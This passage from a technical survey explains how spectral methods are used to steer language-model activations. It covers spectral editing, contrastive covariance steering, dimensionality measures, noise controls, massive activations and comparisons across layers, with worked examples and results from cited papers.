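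The normal edit adds (P₊ − P₋)h to h before rescaling, and reversing the roles of the positive and negative texts subtracts it instead. The normal edit raised MC1 by 2.45 points and the reversed edit lowered it by 1.83, which is good evidence that the difference between the two subspaces is related to truthfulness. The drop alone would be weak evidence, because a less targeted change also lowered the score. Averaging the two projections without rescaling lowered it by 1.1 points. Their sum is usually close to h, so this roughly halves the MLP outputs in 21 layers.

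MC1 stayed exactly at its unedited value when Qiu and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens, which supports the idea that shared content dominates the matrices. In this kind of model, a token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the factual and hallucinated versions have identical activations at every token of the prompt. Averaging mixes the few answer tokens with a long shared prompt, which makes Ω₊ and Ω₋ more alike and shrinks P₊ − P₋. MC1 also did not change when Qiu and colleagues used the activation of a randomly chosen token.

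### Linear and nonlinear editing of bias

Qiu and colleagues also tried to reduce bias on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. In the version they used, the text always contains the information needed to answer, so a biased model can fail by following a stereotype or by declining to choose. Linear spectral editing raised accuracy only from 43.02% to 43.80%. In plots of the activations, the factual and hallucinated answers in HaluEval formed partly separate clusters, but the biased and unbiased answers in BBQ did not, which may explain the small gain.

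They therefore applied a nonlinear function to each coordinate, built the two cross-covariances from the transformed activations, projected, and transformed the result back.

| Function applied first | BBQ accuracy | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.02% | 52.0% |
| None (linear editing) | 43.80% | 51.9% |
| ELU | 46.57% | 52.6% |
| tanh | 48.06% | 51.8% |
| exp(−z²/2α²) | 56.17% | 42.6% |

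Across the six models, the best nonlinear edit for each model raised accuracy by 1.1 to 13.2 points, while the linear edit changed it by −0.2 to 0.8 points.

The whole gain is hard to attribute to better directions. The most successful function gives the same value for z and −z, so no inverse can recover the sign of a coordinate, and the paper's approximate inverse returns z² instead of z. Applying the function and then this inverse therefore changes an activation a lot, even without a projection in between. Tanh and ELU have proper inverses, apart from rounding at the extremes, and their gains were much smaller. A run with the transformation but no projection would separate the effect of the transformation from that of the directions.

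The nonlinear edit also lowered the score on the question-answering test Natural Questions from 22.83 to 14.90 and on the common-sense test HellaSwag from 57.78 to 51.93, while the linear edit lowered no score by more than 0.53. Qiu and colleagues attribute these larger drops to the imperfect inverse.

### Spectral editing in a 2026 comparison

Spectral editing has done less well in more recent tests. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method and five others on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. One task was to make the model write with a given emotion, such as fear or happiness, and an automated judge scored the results from 0 to 100.

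| Method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.5 | 19.7 | 23.2 |
| Spectral editing | 17.7 | 20.9 | 24.8 |
| Adding the difference in means | 58.6 | 61.9 | 78.9 |

The pattern was similar for personality traits, where spectral editing changed the score by about one point in each model. In 20-turn conversations, the edited Qwen3-8B expressed the intended concept in at most 2% of replies, no more often than the unedited model.

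The comparison may understate what spectral editing can do. Xenos and colleagues average activations over all the tokens of a prompt, and if they did this for spectral editing too, they used the variant that gained nothing on TruthfulQA. But weak results on emotions might also be expected, because writing fearfully may shift the activations by much the same vector whatever the prompt, and centred cross-covariances leave out a constant shift.

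### Decomposing contrast vectors

Decomposing the contrast vectors directly cancels most of what the two texts in a pair have in common. Let D be the matrix whose n rows are the contrast vectors, and write each row as dᵢ = δ + eᵢ. Here δ is the difference in means and eᵢ is the deviation of pair i from it. The deviations add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish and

DᵀD = nδδᵀ + Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ.

The term nδδᵀ has rank one and describes the shift that the pairs share. The sum describes how the contrast varies from pair to pair. Centring D subtracts δ from every row, which removes nδδᵀ, so the centred spectrum describes only the variation between pairs.

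Centring can reverse the meaning of a spectrum. If a behaviour shifts every activation by exactly the same vector, one direction describes it. The uncentred matrix then has one non-zero singular value, but the centred matrix is zero. If the shift varies slightly between pairs without a pattern, the centred spectrum is long and flat, even though δ may still work well for steering. A steep centred spectrum means that the contrast varies in a few ways, for example with the length of the answer, but it does not show that the behaviour itself needs only a few directions.

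Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, set out three ways to get k directions from the same matrix D:

- Principal component analysis centres D first and takes the k directions along which the contrast vectors vary most.
- Singular value decomposition takes the k leading right singular vectors of D without centring.
- K-means sorts the contrast vectors into k clusters and uses the average of each cluster as a direction. With k = 1 this is the difference in means.

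The two decompositions give nested subspaces, so the best three directions include the best two. The subspaces from k-means may not be nested, because the clusters change with k. The k-means directions also may not be perpendicular, so the formula h − UUᵀh doesn't apply to them directly. If the directions are the rows of a matrix V, Wang and colleagues project them out with h′ = h − Vᵀ(VVᵀ)†Vh, where † marks the pseudoinverse, which works even if some rows are linearly dependent. To steer, they add a weighted sum of the k directions. They use 200 pairs, so their matrices have at most 200 non-zero singular values.

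The pairing of the texts also matters. Let Σ₊ and Σ₋ be the covariances of the activations with and without the behaviour, and let Γ be the cross-covariance between partners. The covariance of the contrast vectors is

Σ₊ + Σ₋ − Γ − Γᵀ.

Γ is large and most of the shared content cancels when partners are two answers to the same question, but when partners have nothing in common, Γ is close to zero and all the variety within both groups remains. Wang and colleagues use both kinds of data. They study refusals in general by comparing refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless question. To study refusals of harmful requests, they compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, which have no natural pairing with each other.

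The four texts used earlier to introduce contrast vectors show how large the effect can be. Pairing them differently changes the contrast vectors but leaves their average at (2, −2, 0).

| Pairs | Contrast vectors | Squared size along (1, −1, 0)/√2 | Squared size along (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a with 1b, 2a with 2b | (3, −1, 0), (1, −3, 0) | 16 | 4 |
| 1a with 2b, 2a with 1b | (7, 3, 0), (−3, −7, 0) | 16 | 100 |

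With the original pairs, the leading direction is the same as that of the difference in means. After the swap, it is perpendicular to the difference in means and accounts for 86% of the squared size. The texts and activations are the same in both cases, and the spectrum is steep in both, but for unrelated reasons. When texts have no natural partners, the difference in means is safer than the leading singular vector because it doesn't depend on the pairing.

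Results from Xenos and colleagues fit this. One of their baselines subtracts the mean of a reference group from every activation in the target group and takes the leading singular vector, which mixes the difference in means with all the variation inside the target group. This baseline scored lower than the plain difference in means for personality traits in all three models (68.8, 71.8 and 75.8, against 75.2, 77.2 and 77.2), and slightly lower for emotions.

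One advantage of an uncentred decomposition is that it can be computed without knowing which text in a pair shows the behaviour. Swapping the two texts changes the sign of dᵢ, which can ruin the average but leaves dᵢdᵢᵀ, and therefore DᵀD, unchanged. Methods that look for a truth direction without labels rely on pairs in a similar way. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) showed that one of the best known, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), can be rewritten as an eigenvalue problem. It is unrelated to the steering method of Xenos and colleagues, which is also abbreviated CCS.

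The rows of D can also compare two models instead of two texts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) runs the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning and records the difference for each prompt. It centres the matrix of differences, takes the k leading directions c₁, …, cₖ, projects the differences onto them and combines the results into one steering vector, weighting each direction by its share of the variance. Averaged over the prompts, this gives

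v = w₁c₁c₁ᵀδ + … + wₖcₖcₖᵀδ,

where the w's are the weights. The spectrum here acts as a filter on δ, and the final edit still uses only one direction. But the filter keeps only the parts of δ along which the differences vary most. In the four-text example there are none, so v would be zero.

### Contrastive covariance steering

Xenos and colleagues also filter a difference in means, but they choose the filter by comparing the target behaviour with others. Their data contain several classes of text, for example one for each emotion. For a target class t, contrastive covariance steering works as follows:

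1. Average the class means to get a grand mean μ_G, and compute the target's displacement from it, δₜ = μₜ − μ_G.
2. For every class c, compute the scatter S_c, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over the texts in that class. This equals Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ, so it includes both the spread within the class and the class's distance from the grand mean.
3. Subtract the average scatter of the other classes, multiplied by a weight r: Aₜ = Sₜ − r · (average S_c of the others).
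4. Take the k eigenvectors of Aₜ with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix W, and project the displacement onto them: vₜ = WWᵀδₜ.
5. Scale vₜ to length one and add it to every token's activation at one layer, with a strength proportional to the length of that activation.

The matrix Aₜ has large eigenvalues along directions where the target's activations lie far from the grand mean and those of the other classes do not. Its eigenvalues are negative along directions where the other classes spread more than the target. The number k is the size of the filter, and the method always edits one direction, whatever the value of k.

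Suppose δₜ = (2, 2), where the first coordinate reflects the behaviour and the second reflects a topic that happens to be common in the target texts. Let the target's covariance be 1 in each coordinate with no correlation, and let the other classes have an average scatter of 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second, because their topics vary widely. With k = 1, the filtered vector depends on r:

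| r | Aₜ | Topic part of vₜ relative to behaviour part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 4; 4, 5) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (4, 4; 4, −4) | 0.41 |
| 3 | (2, 4; 4, −22) | 0.16 |

Each matrix is written as its two rows, separated by a semicolon. With k = 2, the filter would remove nothing, and vₜ would equal δₜ for every r. The filter also works only if the other classes vary in topic, because it could not separate the topic from the behaviour if they all had the same topic.

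With only two classes, the grand mean lies halfway between them, so the two displacements are equal and opposite and δ_cδ_cᵀ is the same for both. When r = 1 these terms cancel, leaving Aₜ = Σₜ − Σₒ, where Σₒ is the covariance of the other class. The filter then depends only on how differently the two classes spread. Aₜ leaves out the difference in means, which is exactly what the label covariance records on the same texts, and that difference enters only in step 4. This probably applies to the TruthfulQA experiments, where texts are either truthful or untruthful and cross-validation chose r = 1 in five of six cases.

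### A test with a planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested whether the filter removes unwanted content by deliberately adding some. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must include a concept, such as words related to fishing, in its answers to ordinary requests. The AxBench score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings for the concept, the fluency of the text and its relevance to the request.

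They sorted the instructions in their data into five topic groups and built two equal-sized sets, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. From the skewed set, they computed the unfiltered displacement δₜ, the filtered vector vₜ, and a version of δₜ with the known topic direction removed.

| Vector from the skewed set | AxBench score | Cosine similarity with the topic |
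|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Filtered | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Unfiltered, known topic removed | 0.583 | 0 |

The unfiltered vector had scored 0.565 on the balanced set, so the skew lowered its score by 46%. The filtered vector's score fell by only 12%, although the method used no information about the topics.

This is strong evidence that a difference in means can point mostly at something other than the behaviour. It also shows that a matrix with many directions can be useful even when the edit uses only one. But the experiment is small, and the planted topic is easy to filter out because it varies among texts of every concept. The filter would not remove a feature that appears only in the target texts, and neither would a plain difference in means.

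### Steering results and the choice of k

In the full comparison, contrastive covariance steering scored highest of all the activation-editing methods for each of three models on each of four benchmarks (AxBench, TruthfulQA, personality and emotion). On AxBench, its scores were 75% to 151% higher than those of the difference in means, but a simple instruction in the prompt still worked better, scoring about 1.0 compared with 0.78 for contrastive covariance steering on Llama and 0.84 on Gemma. In a blind study, 23 people rated 296 of the AxBench answers, and their ratings put the five methods in the study in the same order as the automated judge did.

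The filter accounts for a large part of the gain. It raised the AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 when applied to a plain difference in means, and by 0.17 to 0.19 when applied to the displacement from the grand mean. The filter also needs few other concepts. With 20 evaluation concepts and k fixed at 16, performance was almost the same with 10 other concepts (0.811) as with 20 (0.814), and it declined with 50.

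The advantage held up in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on concept fell from 93% to 80% with the method. With the difference in means, it fell from 36% to 10%, largely because the model began repeating itself. The method's lead on AxBench was smaller when answers had to be of high quality. With no quality requirement, it raised scores by an average of 404% over the unedited models, compared with 198% for the best of the other methods. Among answers rated at least 1.5 out of 2 for fluency and relevance, the gains were 184% and 138%, measured on the 32 of 50 concepts for which every method could meet that standard.

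The results for k are the most informative about how many directions a behaviour needs. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept by cross-validation, then repeated the comparison with fixed values. The method still beat every other activation-editing method in 11 of the 12 settings with k fixed at 32, and in 10 with k fixed at 32 and r at 1.

| Benchmark and model | k = 32, r = 1 | k = 32, r tuned | Both tuned |
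|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Llama | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AxBench, Gemma | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Personality, Llama | 80.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Personality, Qwen | 84.2 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
| Personality, Gemma | 76.5 | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama | 79.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen | 75.4 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma | 89.3 | 90.2 | 92.2 |

On AxBench, most of the benefit came from tuning r, which sets how strongly the filter rejects what the other classes share. Tuning k as well added only 0.02 or 0.03. On personality and TruthfulQA, it added between 0.4 and 2.0 points out of 100.

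Because performance depends so little on k, cross-validation can land on very different values. For the same personality trait, the chosen k often differed widely between models:

| Trait | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| Conscientiousness | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Extraversion | 2 | 32 | 4 |
| Neuroticism | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Openness | 32 | 1 | 1 |

The chosen k is best read as a setting that worked for one filter on one set of texts, not as a count of the directions that carry the trait. The values for openness, 1 in Qwen and 32 in Llama, are therefore weak evidence that the trait has more dimensions in Llama. For TruthfulQA, Xenos and colleagues chose k twice for each model, using different parts of the benchmark, and got 16 and 32 for Llama, 8 and 32 for Qwen, and 4 and 8 for Gemma. Since k varies this much within one model and one behaviour, much of the variation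 between models may be noise. The values also depend on r, which cross-validation chose at the same time and which ranged from 0 to 10 for the personality traits.

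## From a spectrum to a number of directions

Researchers often calculate the number of directions directly from a spectrum instead of tuning it on steering results. Depending on the measure, the same spectrum can give 1 direction or 13. Random noise and a few very large coordinates can also change the number.

### Ways to count

Suppose the rows of a centred matrix are activations or contrast vectors, and its singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The share of the variance along direction i is pᵢ = σᵢ²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix give the same shares without squaring.

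One way to count directions is to choose a cumulative-variance threshold, such as 90%, and find the smallest number of directions whose shares of the variance add up to it. Each direction's share is proportional to its squared singular value. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) uses this kind of count to justify a low-rank method, reporting that three principal components explain over 90% of the variance across personality directions.

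Other measures summarise the whole spectrum. Del Giudice (2020) describes effective dimension as the number of perpendicular directions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the actual ones. The participation ratio is one version:

PR = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …).

The participation ratio is computed from the squared singular values. It equals D if D directions have equal variance and the rest have none. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out that adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio.

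The entropy-based effective rank is

exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …).

*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) defines effective rank using each singular value's share of the total, σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …). Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use shares of the squared singular values instead, in a method for changing a model's default language. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses "effective rank" to mean the participation ratio. Two papers can therefore correctly report different effective ranks for the same matrix.

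The last approach is to look for a gap, usually where the ratio σᵢ/σᵢ₊₁ is largest. Squaring the singular values changes the ratios but not which one is largest. Saha and colleagues round the effective rank up to a whole number and keep that many directions, or fewer if the largest gap comes earlier.

### One spectrum, many answers

Consider a spectrum with variance shares of 0.70, 0.15, 0.05 and ten of 0.01.

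| Measure | Computed from | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | either | 13 |
| 90% of the variance | squares | 3 |
| 99% of the variance | squares | 12 |
| Participation ratio | squares | 1.9 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | squares | 3.1 |
| Entropy-based effective rank, original definition | singular values | 8.9 |
| Largest ratio between neighbours | either | 3 |
| Largest difference between neighbours | either | 1 |

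"Low-rank" therefore means little unless the author names the measure. Much of the disagreement comes from how heavily each measure counts weak directions. The formula (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q)) gives weak directions less weight as q increases. It equals the rank when q = 0, approaches the entropy measure as q approaches 1, and equals the participation ratio when q = 2. As q grows without limit, it approaches 1/p₁, which is 1.4 here.

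The measures differ most when many weak directions together hold a lot of the variance, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes for the entropy measure and the participation ratio. If one direction holds half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the participation ratio gives 4 directions, the entropy measure 63 and the 90% threshold 801.

A single number also leaves out the shape of the spectrum. Two directions with 60% and 40% of the variance have a participation ratio of 1.9, the same as the 13 directions above. The 99% threshold keeps nine of the ten weakest directions in that example, but all ten are equally strong, so which nine it keeps is arbitrary.

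A count can be low even when none of the directions is weak in absolute terms. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how sharply a model's loss curves along eight directions in its weights that are linked to misalignment, and along eight random ones. The participation ratio of the curvatures was 3.55 for the misalignment directions and 7.12 for the random ones. The misalignment ratio was low because a few of those directions had exceptionally high curvature. When Nadaf ranked each set by curvature, every misalignment direction had a higher curvature than the random direction of the same rank.

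For activations on ordinary text, a low count can be a sign of failed training. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight copies of a small transformer with a 768-dimensional residual stream. The participation ratio in the early layers was 98 to 107 in the five copies that trained successfully and 30 to 46 in the three that did not. The ratio also varies by layer, so a count from one layer is a poor description of the whole model.

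The singular values of a covariance matrix are already variances, so squaring them needs care. In the example, it would give the leading direction 95% of the total, so 1 direction would be enough to reach 90% and 2 to reach 99%. Spectral editing applies its threshold K to the squared singular values of a cross-covariance, so K = 99% is less strict than 99% of the variance would be.

### How large a difference random labels produce

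Even if a behaviour label has nothing to do with the activations, the two groups of texts will have slightly different means. The average of n activations with covariance Σ has covariance Σ/n. The difference between two independent averages, from n₁ and n₂ texts, therefore has covariance Σ(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). Its expected squared length is the trace of that matrix, i.e. the sum of its diagonal entries:

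tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

With a trace of 400 and 100 texts in each group, the expected squared length is 400 × 0.02 = 8, so noise alone typically gives a length of about √8, or 2.8. A measured difference in means of length 3 would therefore be weak evidence that the true means differ. The noise is also uneven across directions. If Σ had the spectrum in the table, 70% of the expected squared length would lie along the leading principal component.

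Chen and Qin (2010) remove this bias in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*. The squared length of a difference in means is a sum of products between pairs of data points, and the bias comes from the products of each point with itself. Without those products, the expected value equals the true squared distance, which is zero for random labels.

Their variance formula shows how much the noise varies. In the example, if 100 directions share the variance equally, the squared length has a standard deviation of about 1.1 around its mean of 8. With a participation ratio of 4, the standard deviation rises to about 5.7. An unusually long difference in means is therefore more likely to arise by chance when the spectrum is steep.

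The same noise affects ratios that seem to correct for spread. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) divides the squared length of the difference in means by the sum of the traces of the two groups' covariance matrices. With n texts per group, random labels give a ratio of about 1/n, so noise alone would produce a value of about 0.01 with 100 texts per group.

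### The spectrum of pure noise

Noise also produces a sloping spectrum. Suppose n texts have d independent coordinates, each with variance one. Every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is one, but those estimated from the texts are not. For large n and d, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the non-zero ones between

(1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))².

If the coordinates are independent noise with variance 1, every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is 1, but the eigenvalues estimated from a sample are spread out. With 4,096 coordinates and 200 texts, the nonzero eigenvalues run from about 12 to 31, and the rest are zero. Even with ten times as many texts as coordinates, the largest eigenvalue is almost four times the smallest.

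*Distribution of singular values in large sample cross-covariance matrices* (Swain, Ridout and Nemenman, 2025) extended the law to cross-covariances. For two unrelated sets of N₁ and N₂ coordinates with variance one, measured on T texts, the singular values are on the scale of √(N₁N₂)/T. Two sets of 4,096 coordinates and 200 texts give values from about 14 to 27, although the true cross-covariance is zero. This noise shrinks with more texts. In financial data, *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (2009) found that only one or perhaps two singular values rose above the noise.

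These formulas assume independent coordinates, but the coordinates of real activations are strongly correlated. A singular value above the Marchenko–Pastur range therefore shows that the activations have some structure, which could come from topic, grammar or text length.

The number of texts limits the rank, so it also limits these counts. The 13 non-zero values in the table could be the most that 14 centred contrast vectors allow. The same limit affects the personality result above. If the matrix has one row for each of the Big Five traits, it has at most four non-zero singular values after centring, and three of them would hold 75% of the variance even if the five trait directions were perpendicular and equally long. The reported 90% is higher than that, but it is less striking than 90% in a space of thousands of dimensions.

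The participation ratio is biased well before it reaches this limit. Suppose n centred activations all have length one and the true participation ratio is D. The estimate depends on the average squared inner product over all pairs of texts, including each text with itself. Two different texts contribute 1/D on average, but a text paired with itself always contributes 1. As a result,

1/PR ≈ 1/n + 1/D.

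Small datasets make activations look lower-dimensional than they are. If the true dimensionality is 50, 100 texts give an estimate of about 33, and 25 texts give about 17.

Chun and colleagues derive a more general version of this formula for data in which some coordinates are also unobserved. Their corrected estimator uses only products between different texts, much like Chen and Qin's correction. On artificial data it recovered a true dimension of 50. In tests on Llama 3 with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages, the usual estimate depended strongly on the number of sentences, but the corrected one hardly did.

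### Shuffled labels, new texts and resampling

Label permutation measures the noise without assuming independent coordinates. The researcher shuffles the labels among the texts many times, reruns the whole analysis after each shuffle and checks how often the shuffled result is as large as the real one.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared two groups of texts on thousands of features that a separate network had learned from a model's activations, then repeated the comparison 200 times with the group labels shuffled. The largest difference in any feature was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 with shuffled ones. It matters that both figures are maximums, because the largest of thousands of noisy numbers is large even when each is usually small.

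One way to estimate the number of directions from a spectrum is to count the eigenvalues that are larger than expected from noise. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) counts an eigenvalue as signal if it exceeds the 95th percentile of eigenvalues at the same rank in randomised data. Kritchman and Nadler (2008) instead test the eigenvalues one at a time, using random matrix theory to decide whether the kth largest could be noise.

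What the test shows depends on what the researcher shuffles. To test for truthfulness in spectral editing, it would be better to randomly swap the factual and hallucinated answers within each question than to shuffle which answer goes with which prompt. Shuffling answers across prompts would test whether prompts and answers share any content, which they obviously do.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes two controls for steering. Random vectors drawn with the same covariance as the activations test whether any typical direction would have the effect. Shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect without the real labels. For a plain difference in means, the two controls are nearly equivalent, because shuffling the labels yields an approximately normal vector whose covariance is proportional to the activations' covariance, Σ.

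With paired texts, flipping the sign of each contrast vector at random is the equivalent of shuffling. *SteerCheck* (2026) shows that the resulting direction can still resemble the real one. Luo, Liang and Xuan built a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, along with 320 sign-flipped versions. Of these, 25.3% had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real direction, compared with none of 320 fully random directions. They then scaled every vector to have the same side effect on unrelated text. Four sign-flipped vectors changed the target behaviour more than the real vector did, and all four had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with the real vector.

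Randomly flipping the signs of the n contrast vectors and averaging them gives a vector with covariance DᵀD/n², where the rows of D are the contrast vectors. DᵀD includes the term nδδᵀ, which comes from the real difference in means δ. More pairs therefore make the flipped average shorter but don't necessarily make it less aligned with δ. This makes sign flips more useful for testing the length of a difference in means than for testing the effect of its direction after rescaling.

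Completely random directions have the opposite weakness as a baseline, because almost any real structure exceeds it. Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four subject areas and measured overlap as the average squared cosine between subspaces. The mean overlap was 0.513, while random subspaces in 5,120 dimensions would overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078. But subspaces for writing style, extracted the same way, overlapped by 0.801. The comparison with random subspaces shows that the persona subspaces share structure, but not that they share more than subspaces for other features of text do.

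Another check is to test on new texts. Suppose activations are normally distributed and vary equally along 100 directions, with a total variance of 400. With 100 texts per group and random labels, the difference in means would correctly classify about 76% of the texts used to compute it, but only 50% of new ones. A more flexible linear classifier could perfectly fit any labelling of 200 texts in 4,096 dimensions, as long as the activations are linearly independent. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) combines both checks by shuffling the labels and measuring accuracy on held-out data. To check a spectrum, a researcher can choose directions using half the texts and measure how much of the variance in the other half lies along them.

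Bootstrap stability shows whether the directions depend on which texts were sampled. Saha and colleagues resample their texts with replacement, recompute the r-dimensional subspace each time and compare the results using tr(PP′)/r, where P and P′ are the projections onto two of the subspaces. The score is 1 for identical subspaces and about r/d for random ones. Comparing subspaces is safer than comparing single directions, because directions with nearly equal singular values can mix from one sample to the next. A stable subspace may still be unrelated to the behaviour, since the effects of topic and text length are also reproducible.

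### A few very large coordinates

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first. They are a very stable feature of many language models. Early feed-forward layers produce these activations, which help create attention sinks. Attention sinks are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content.

A few such values can dominate the variance. Suppose that 4,095 of 4,096 coordinates each have variance one, and the remaining coordinate is 2,000 at one token in every 128 and zero at the others. That one coordinate accounts for 88% of the total variance.

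The latest measurements are in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026), which studied the middle layers of ten open models released between 2019 and 2024. The leading principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If its share is p₁, the participation ratio is at most 1/p₁², whatever the rest of the spectrum.

| Model | Variance on the leading component | Highest possible participation ratio |
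|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 1.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 1.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 2.04 |

Suppose we add a direction to the 13-direction example that holds 97% of the total variance, and the original 13 keep their relative strengths. The participation ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.06 and the entropy measure from 3.1 to 1.2. The number of directions needed to reach 90% of the variance falls from 3 to 1, and the number needed to reach 99% falls from 12 to 2.

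A high share of explained variance can hide large errors when one component holds most of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a small number of learned directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, these explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the leading component.

Subtracting one text's activation from another's cancels a massive activation only if it is equally large in both. Averaging over tokens can make the sizes differ. If the first token has a value of 2,000 in one coordinate and the other tokens have zero, the average is 100 for a text of 20 tokens and 80 for one of 25. The contrast vector then has a component of 20 that reflects only the difference in length between the texts.

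Dropping the first token is simple but doesn't work for every model. It cut the leading component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. Removing tokens with unusually long activations is more general. Delisle and Tan tested this on sparse autoencoders that other researchers released for Qwen models in 2026. Removing about 0.8% of activations shrank the gap between total error and error outside the leading component from a factor of 92–220 to about 1.03. By their formula, the leading component's share fell from about 99% to 3%. In GPT-2, scaling each token's activation to a standard size also nearly closed the gap.

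Another option is to project out the leading component before computing the spectrum. Delisle and Tan did this before training their autoencoders, then added the component back when the model ran, because the model uses it for attention sinks. So an edit may need to preserve a direction that distorts the count.

The distortion also affects the choice of directions for editing. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the 50 features that a standard importance test ranked highest. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When the ranking left out features aligned with the leading component, the success rate rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where the leading component is less dominant, the rate was 64–65% either way.

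## Comparing spectra across layers

The same texts produce a different matrix at every layer of a model. Researchers compare these matrices to find out where a behaviour appears, whether it takes up more directions at some layers than at others, and which layers to edit. These comparisons can mislead, because activations also change in size and orientation between layers for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

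### The procedure

1. Run the same texts through the model and record the activation at the same token position in every layer.
2. Build the same matrix at each layer, with the same centring.
3. Put the layers on a common scale.
4. Compare the total strength of the matrices (the sum of the singular values or of their squares), their decay (an effective dimension) and their orientation (whether the leading directions span the same subspace).

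Using the same texts at every layer keeps the limit on rank the same, but higher participation ratios are still underestimated more. With 100 texts, true participation ratios of 10 and 70 would be estimated at about 9 and 41, so a sevenfold difference between two layers would look like a 4.5-fold one.

The comparison also depends on which activations the researcher records. A difference that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there in later layers unless something cancels it. A large difference in the residual stream therefore shows that the information is present at that depth, while a large difference in an MLP output shows that the layer contributes to that information.

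### Summed singular values in six models

In 2024, Qiu and colleagues compared the layers of six models: three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, two sizes of Gemma, and Mistral 7B. They took factual and hallucinated answers from HaluEval, built the label covariance at every layer and added up its singular values. In most of the models, the sum was largest in the layers nearest the output. In Gemma, it was large near both the input and the output.

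They then edited three layers of LLaMA-2-Chat-7B at a time to see whether the top layers mattered more.

| Layers edited | TruthfulQA MC1 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.96 |
| Bottom three | 36.23 |
| Top three | 38.43 |
| Top 21 (best setting) | 39.41 |

Editing the top three layers raised the score by about 12 of the 817 questions, and editing the bottom three lowered it by about six. These results agree with the layer analysis, but the effect is small and was measured in only one model. Gemma would have been a better test, because its sums suggest that the bottom layers are worth editing too.

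With two classes of equal size and centred activations, the label covariance has only one nonzero singular value. The sum is then ‖δ‖/(2√2), where δ is the difference in class means, and it doesn't measure decay. Without centring, the mean that the classes share would usually dominate the sum.

The sum is also a poor guide to which layers spectral editing should work at. The centred edit ignores any shift that is the same for every question, so a layer with a long δ could still contain little that the edit can use.

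### Activations grow with depth

Doubling all the activations at a layer doubles δ and every singular value of the label covariance or of a matrix of contrast vectors, and it quadruples the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. These increases need not reflect any change in the behaviour, because most current transformers rescale each activation before it enters a block. The next block would therefore compute the same output as before.

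In real models, activations grow across layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the length of the residual stream increased by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth in every model it tested. If δ stayed at a constant fraction of the activations' length, growth by a factor of 4.4 would multiply the singular value of the label covariance by 4.4 and the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance by about 19.

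Growth of this kind might explain part of the result in LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, where Qiu and colleagues describe the trend across layers as exponential. However, they recorded MLP outputs, which need not grow at the same rate as the residual stream. They also plotted "normalised" sums without defining the normalisation. If they divided each layer's value by the total over all layers, this would make different models comparable but would not remove the growth within each model.

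### Putting layers on a common scale

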